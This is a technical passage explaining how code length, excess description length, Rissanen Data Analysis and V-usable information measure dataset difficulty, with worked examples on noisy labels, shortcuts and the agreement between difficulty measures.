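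The regret term would be a problem even without the binomial term. It comes from Markov's inequality, a general limit on how far a quantity can exceed its average. Because the inequality is so general, it multiplies the regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence. Learner A's regret of 840 bits becomes 33,600 bits, or 21 bits for each of its 1,600 labels, while even a limit of 1 bit per label allows an error rate of 50%.

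The version for deterministic training directly bounds the number of test errors, but it too allows all n test labels to be wrong, whatever the training error and regret. So the experiments are the only evidence that regret predicts generalization, and so far they cover only ResNets on two datasets of small photographs.

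## Using code length to measure how hard a dataset is

Excess description length and regret describe what a learner took from its labels. If the learner stays the same, the code length also measures how hard the dataset is for it, and harder datasets take more bits. With the best network that Blier and Ollivier tried on each dataset, the online code takes 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 is much harder. You can't tell why from the code length alone, because labels can take many bits for different reasons.

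### Random labels

Labels chosen at random are the hardest possible, since no code can shorten them except by luck. There are 2 to the power 1,000 ways to label 1,000 examples with two classes, but fewer than 2 to the power 990 strings of under 990 binary digits, and each string can stand for only one set of labels. If a coin toss decides each label, the chance that Alice can save more than 10 bits is therefore below one in 1,024.

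Blier and Ollivier prove the general version. With probability at least $1 - 2^{-\delta}$, n random labels in K classes take at least

$$n \log_2 K - \delta - 1 \ \text{bits}$$

under any code. The result covers every code at once, because they count the length of the whole program that prints the labels. A code invented to suit the labels would have to be part of that program.

Labels with a long code aren't necessarily random. A short computer program can produce 1,000 binary labels that look like coin tosses, and anyone who knows the program can send them in a few hundred bits. A classifier trained on those labels wouldn't find the program, so its code would be about as long as the uniform code. A classifier's code length is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the labels' shortest description.

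The counting argument explains why the variational code in Blier and Ollivier's MNIST experiment was no shorter than the uniform code when the labels were random. Memorising a label saves at most 3.3 bits, and the weights need about as many bits to store it, so training that minimises the total code length of the labels and weights gains nothing by memorising. Blier and Ollivier conclude that the network's parameters hold no information, but this is true only of the network trained on the variational objective. A network that has memorised all 60,000 random labels must hold about 199 kilobits of information about them.

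They didn't run the online code on random labels, but memorising earlier labels wouldn't shorten that code either, because random labels carry no information about later ones.

### Noisy labels and slow learning

Random labels take the most bits, although there is nothing in them to learn. A perfectly regular rule can also take many bits if the learner needs many examples to find it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels in two equally common classes. In one version, the learner finds the rule almost at once, but the annotators mislabelled 11% of the examples. Each label then takes 0.5 bits on average, or 500 bits in all. In another version, every label is correct, but the learner can only guess until it has seen 500 labels. Those 500 labels take 1 bit each and the rest take none, so the total is again 500 bits. The third row of the table combines 5% of labels flipped with a rule that the learner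 finds after 300 labels.

| Dataset | Bits per label, 1–300 | Bits per label, 301–500 | Bits per label, 501–1,000 | Total, bits | Final accuracy | Total for 10,000 labels, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% flipped, rule found at once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 89% | 5,000 |
| None flipped, rule found after 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| 5% flipped, rule found after 300 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 500 | 95% | 3,078 |

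The learning curve distinguishes the three datasets. It levels off at the number of bits per label that more training won't remove. The area between the curve and that level is the excess description length (EDL), the number of extra bits needed to learn the rule. EDL is 0 bits for the first dataset, 500 for the second and 214 for the third. Collecting more labels also separates the datasets, because another 1,000 labels add 500 bits to the first dataset's code and none to the second's.

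The method works only if the curve has levelled off. If the second dataset had stopped at 400 labels, its curve would have been flat at 1 bit per label, like the curve for random labels. A curve can also level off above zero without noisy labels, either because the inputs lack the information needed to determine the label or because the learner can't represent the rule. For example, if the label is whether exactly one of two switches is on, a linear classifier stays at 1 bit per label however much data it gets.

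Training a more capable learner can rule out the last explanation if its curve levels off at the same height. A second annotator can label the same examples to test for noise. If each annotator makes independent mistakes on 11% of them, the two will disagree on about 20%.

### Rissanen Data Analysis

Perez and colleagues avoid interpreting a single code length. Their method, Rissanen Data Analysis, compares the code for a dataset's labels with and without some addition to the inputs. They call the addition a capability and write it as a function f of the input x. The capability is useful if

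$$L(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, f) < L(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

In theory, L is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels. That length can't be computed, so the block-wise online code is used instead. Both sides of the comparison use the same learner, so its weaknesses partly cancel out.

Perez and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew what result to expect. CLEVR is a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects with questions about them, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. That question is easier for someone who already knows how many there are of each. They added the true answers to such subquestions to the input and trained a network that combines an image model with a text model to choose among 27 answers. The code became shorter for all three types of question they tried. It shortened more for the two types that compare numbers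 or attributes, where the subanswers settle the question without the picture. It shortened less for questions about whether two objects share a property.

HotpotQA questions are meant to require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks whether Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier come from the same country. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant. Researchers disagreed about whether splitting such questions into subquestions helps a model answer them. Perez and colleagues marked the paragraphs that held the answers to the subquestions and compared five ways of choosing which paragraphs to mark. One way used the two correct paragraphs, and the other four used automatic methods that write subquestions and look for the answers.

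Every method shortened the code for a network trained from scratch. The correct paragraphs helped most, followed by subquestions from a small model trained to imitate GPT-3. The simplest automatic method, which retrieves existing questions that resemble the original, helped least. When the same architecture was pretrained on text, all five methods still shortened the code, but by less.

Earlier studies had found little benefit from subquestions because they measured only final performance. In the pretrained network, the saving from subquestions was small at first, grew as the loss fell, and then shrank again. Perez and colleagues suggest that a model needs some grasp of the task before subquestions help, and that with enough examples it learns to do without them. A test at the end of training therefore measures the benefit when it is small, while the code length adds up the benefit over the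 whole learning curve.

They add that models with and without subquestions approach the same minimum loss, H(Y|X), as data accumulate. This is true of the automatic methods, which can't add information because they compute everything from the question and paragraphs. The correct paragraphs come from people, so using them may also lower the minimum.

**e-SNLI.** SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For e-SNLI, people also marked the words that decide each case and wrote a short explanation. In one pair, a couple are dancing in a crowd in the first sentence and alone in the second, and the annotator explained that being in a crowd means not being alone. Perez and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, whose labels take about 15,850 bits under the uniform code, and let Alice choose among ten models for each block.

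Marking the decisive words shortened the code greatly. Masking all the other words shortened it almost as much, but masking the decisive words instead was little better than showing only the pattern of marks. Explanations also shortened the code, but less than the marks did.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people wrote the explanations to justify the correct label. Explaining that being in a crowd means not being alone nearly gives away the answer "contradiction". The code length doesn't count the explanations Bob receives, so it leaves out some information about the labels that it should include. The experiment does show that a model can use such reasons, but not how much a model would gain from reasons it produced itself without seeing the label.

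Other researchers had shuffled the words in a model's test sentences, found that its answers hardly changed, and concluded that models ignore word order on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. Perez and colleagues shuffled the words in the training examples as well, so that the model wasn't tested on a kind of text it hadn't trained on. On every task, the code was shorter with the words in order. On MNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI but more varied text, the code for the labels was 75% as long as the class-frequency code with the words shuffled and 50% as long with them in order. If the three classes are equally common, that saves about 0.4 bits per label. On CoLA, where the label says whether a sentence is grammatical, the labels didn't compress at all without word order.

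Masking any words removes information, so Perez and colleagues compared masking each kind of word with masking the same share of words at random. Adjectives mattered much more than random words for judging the sentiment of a text, and verbs mattered for grammaticality. Nouns mattered less than random words on the entailment tasks.

To look for gender bias, they masked either the masculine or the feminine words, using two lists of about 530 words each with a similar mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Masking the masculine words lengthened the code more on SST-2, the sentiment task, and on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases. No GLUE task showed the reverse. Feminine words were more frequent than masculine words on SST-2 (2.7% of words compared with 2.2%), so counting words wouldn't have revealed the imbalance. The imbalance shows only that masculine words helped more in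 predicting these labels, not whether a model trained on them would treat men and women differently.

### Difficulty depends on the learner

Perez and colleagues interpret a code length only in relation to others from the same learner, because another learner may find a different dataset hard. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 film reviews to sort into positive and negative, and another has 1,000 rows of twenty numbers, where the label says whether the seventh number is above 0.5. A decision tree and a pretrained language model might produce these code lengths:

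| Learner | Film reviews, bits | Rows of numbers, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on word counts or numbers | 850 | 80 |
| Pretrained language model | 250 | 600 |

The tree tests one column at a time, which is what the second dataset requires. The language model has already learned which words express approval, but it must still learn which of twenty numbers matters. Both rankings are valid, and two learners are likely to rank the datasets differently in this way when each already has the knowledge or structure that one of the datasets requires.

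The ranking can also change with the size of the dataset, even for one learner. Of the two 500-bit datasets without a mixture of causes, the noisy one is easier at 500 labels, taking 250 bits instead of the clean one's 500, but it is ten times harder at 10,000 labels. With enough labels, the ranking depends on the noise for every learner that can represent both rules, because the bits needed to find a rule become a small part of the total. These learners therefore disagree mostly about small datasets.

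Pretraining makes a rule easier to find but can't remove noise from the labels. It may make a dataset with a complicated rule easier than one with a simple rule and many mistakes, even though the first would be harder for a network trained from scratch on 1,000 labels. It can also change which additions to the input are useful, as the smaller benefit from HotpotQA's subquestions shows.

The same dependence matters when choosing problems for training language models to reason. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a single problem may be too hard for one model, useful for another and too easy for a third. The label "medium" also leaves out the prompt format, the number of attempts and the randomness setting used to estimate the difficulty. The primer recommends publishing difficulty scores with a date and the name of the model that produced them.

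### Shortcuts that get abandoned as data grow

A dataset can also have a short code because it contains an easy clue unrelated to the intended task. Neural networks tend to rely on such clues, which is known as simplicity bias. In photographs of land birds and water birds, for example, the background often predicts the label, so a network may learn to recognise water instead of birds.

Marty and colleagues treat the choice between clues as a compression problem. A model p that uses a certain clue takes L(p) bits to describe and leaves an average of ℓ(p) bits per label, so with N labels the total is

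$$L(p) + N\,\ell(p).$$

Plotted against N, each model is a straight line. A simple clue starts low and rises steeply, while a complicated but reliable one starts higher and rises slowly. The lines cross at

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{\ell(p_1) - \ell(p_2)},$$

and the theory is that a learner switches from the first clue to the second at about that point.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was 5 or higher. Each image also had a colour that matched the label in 75% of cases, so encoding the labels from colour alone takes 0.81 bits per label. Suppose that colour takes 20 bits to learn, while digit shape takes 800 bits to learn but leaves only 0.05 bits per label. Colour then gives the shorter total code up to about 1,025 images (780 / 0.76), after which digit shape does.

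In a second version, more data made the model less reliable. Colour alone could not predict the label, because it matched the labels one way in half of the images and the opposite way in the other half. Each image also had a small pattern in its last column of pixels that showed which half it belonged to, with 50 possible patterns for each half. Colour and pattern together determined the label exactly. The digit's shape matched the label only 85% of the time, because the researchers had flipped 15% of the labels. With a moderate amount of data, the network relied on the digits. With much more data, it memorised the patterns, and its predictions would fail on images with new ones. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a model from relying on unreliable features.

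To estimate L(p) for a clue, they shuffled all the other clues so that only that one predicted the label. They then trained the network on growing amounts of this data and measured the area between the learning curve and its final loss. To see which clue a network relied on when all were present, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across settings that varied the strength of each clue and the number of patterns. The real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they switch all at once.

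This is good evidence that how quickly a network learns each of two clues alone determines which one it uses. It is weaker evidence that networks are optimal compressors in general, because the description lengths were measured with the same kind of network. Yang and colleagues prove only that such an area is an upper limit on a particular description length, and only under a condition that is hard to check. The experiments also used a small network with two hidden layers, one artificial task, and clues that the researchers could separate cleanly, whereas real photographs contain many overlapping, partly reliable clues.

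A short code may therefore describe the shortcut. The code length of a network trained on a few hundred of the coloured digits would depend on how easy the colours are to learn, and hardly at all on the difficulty of recognising the digits.

### Usable information

Code length includes both the bits needed to learn a rule and the noise that remains. Another measure leaves out the bits needed to learn the rule. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that mutual information ignores limits on computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message holds as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it is useless to any realistic reader.

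They therefore restrict the reader to a family V of models, such as all the networks that one architecture can represent. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any model in the family can reach with the input, and H_V(Y) the lowest without it. The V-usable information is the difference,

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If V contains every possible function, V-usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation on the input can increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. Decrypting a message does this, as does a network that turns pixels into features. V-usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that any model in the family can also ignore its input. They also prove that an estimate from a sample approaches the true value as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on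 how flexible the family is.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a dataset as difficult for a family of models when it has little usable information. Estimating it requires training two models, one on the real inputs and one on empty inputs, and comparing their losses on held-out examples. The same two models give a score for each example, which they call pointwise V-information:

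$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

Here g′ is the model given the input, and g is the model given only an empty input. With three equally common classes, g gives the true label probability 1/3. If g′ gives it 0.9, the input saves 1.43 bits, which is the score. If g′ gives it 0.05, the input has made the prediction worse and the score is −2.74 bits.

On SNLI, these scores had correlations above 0.8 across four language models and above 0.85 across random seeds. On CoLA, which has less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. On SNLI, MultiNLI (MNLI) and CoLA, models began to misclassify examples when the score fell below about 0.5 bits. For three equally common classes, a score of 0.5 bits corresponds to a probability of 0.47 for the true label, just under the 0.5 needed to guarantee that no other class is more probable.

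A low score may mean that the example is hard or that its label is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged several of the ten lowest-scoring CoLA sentences to be mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical. Similarly, a dataset's code length doesn't separate noise from slow learning.

Researchers have also used the measure to find shortcuts. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, the text of a post contained 0.724 bits of information about the label that the language model BERT could use. Deleting everything except 50 potentially offensive words left 0.490 bits. A model could therefore do fairly well by spotting those words without understanding the posts. In SNLI, the second sentence alone contained about half as much usable information as the full pair, although the label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences relate.

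Shuffling the words in SNLI removed only about 6% of the usable information. In Rissanen Data Analysis, shuffling the words in MNLI halved the saving, from 50% of the class-frequency code to 25%. Differences between the datasets may explain some of the gap. The measures may also contribute, because V-usable information estimates how well the models predict after training, while the online code for 10,000 examples includes every earlier stage of learning, when word order may help more.

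With unlimited labels, the V-usable information in the two 500-bit datasets is 0.5 bits per label for the noisy one and 1 bit for the clean one. By this measure the noisy dataset is harder, and the 500 labels needed to find the clean dataset's rule don't count. V-usable information suits someone who has plenty of labels and wants to know how good the predictions can get, while code length is better for someone who must pay for every label.

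### Does the order of the examples matter?

Ethayarajh and colleagues consider Rissanen Data Analysis unsuitable for measuring difficulty because its result depends on the order of the examples. The objection is partly right. In *A compression perspective on curriculum learning*, Jiang and Zhou (2025) point out that some orders give shorter codes than others, and suggest searching for the best one to plan a model's training. For small networks, they found orders that worked much better than random shuffling.

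In their setting, though, Alice sends Bob whole documents, so she can use any order without describing it. When Bob already has the inputs and lacks only the labels, he must know which input each label belongs to. Specifying one order of 10,000 examples takes about 118,000 bits, far more than the labels take. An order computed from the inputs alone adds no bits, but it is then part of the learner.

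Averaging code length over random orders of the data removes most of its dependence on the order. Perez and colleagues average over five seeds, which estimates the expected code length for a dataset of the same size drawn from the same source. This expected length is as well defined as usable information. It depends on the number of labels, which usable information doesn't in theory, but in practice estimates of usable information do too, because they come from models trained on a finite dataset.

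The objection is stronger for single examples. In an online code, the tenth label takes more bits than the nine-thousandth even if both are equally hard, because the model had trained on fewer examples when it predicted the tenth. Averaging each example's code length over many random orders would even this out, but every order requires a new set of training runs, while the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues needs only two runs.

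### How well difficulty measures agree

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that difficulty has no generally accepted rigorous definition for training data. It lists measures based on a model's loss, on how predictable the text is to a language model, on ratings by a separate model, and on length. Researchers often use measures that take little compute in place of those that take more, so it matters whether the two kinds agree.

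Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage tested this on 3,647 SNLI examples in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026). They compared properties of the text, such as sentence length, rare words and readability, with two measures that depend on the task. The first was the disagreement among the people who labelled each example, and the second was how three language models handled the example during training, averaged over ten seeds. The text properties had correlations of at most 0.1 with human disagreement and 0.05 with the models' behaviour. Together they explained less than 10% of the variation.

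Human disagreement did better, with a correlation of 0.24 with the models' average loss and −0.30 with their confidence in the correct label. Toborek and colleagues conclude that only the measures tied to the task agree. But a correlation of 0.3 explains only about 9% of the variation, so human disagreement leaves most of the models' difficulties unexplained. This suggests that, when measuring a dataset's code length, disagreement between annotators can reveal some of the noise but can't replace the learning curve.

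Measures of difficulty taken from training also depend on the network. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, a convolutional one and a transformer, on retinal scans and bird photographs. They counted how often each network got a training image right and later got it wrong again. On the retinal scans, the rank correlation between the counts from two runs of the same network was 0.45 for one architecture and 0.59 for the other, and the correlation between the architectures was 0.30. So some images were difficult for both networks, but much of the difficulty was specific to one network or one run.

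The correlations above 0.8 for SNLI don't contradict this. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared language models with similar architectures, and a difference in log loss on held-out text is a smoother measure than a record of right and wrong answers.

*Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image models on scientific data, averages several measures of hardness, such as how fast a network learns an example, how often it forgets it, and how early in the network's layers the right answer emerges. It uses several because a single measure may reflect membership of a particular subgroup rather than hardness. An average is steadier, but it puts mislabelled, unusual and truly complicated examples on one scale, and someone who wants to remove wrong labels needs to tell these apart. According to Daga and Ramu, Maini and colleagues used a second training split to separate rare examples from mislabelled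 ones.

Difficulty can also be a matter of computation. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, count the training steps needed to reach a chosen accuracy with 99% probability, including restarts from new random weights. If a share P of runs succeeds within i steps, the number of steps required is

$$i \times \frac{\log(1 - 0.99)}{\log(1 - P)},$$

with the second factor rounded up to a whole number of runs. If half of the runs succeed within 200 steps, seven runs are enough, for a total of 1,400 steps. If 90% succeed within 600 steps, two runs are enough and the total is 1,200, so the longer runs are the better choice. In tests with 11 kinds of model on five datasets, difficulty depended on both the model and the target accuracy.

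The number of training steps needed to reach a target accuracy doesn't measure how many labels a classifier needs, because every run trains on the full dataset from the first step. Label noise can also make a target unreachable, instead of adding a steady amount to the measure. On the dataset with 11% of its labels flipped, a classifier may reach 85% accuracy in very few steps, but no number of steps is enough to reach 95% on new labels with the same share of mistakes.
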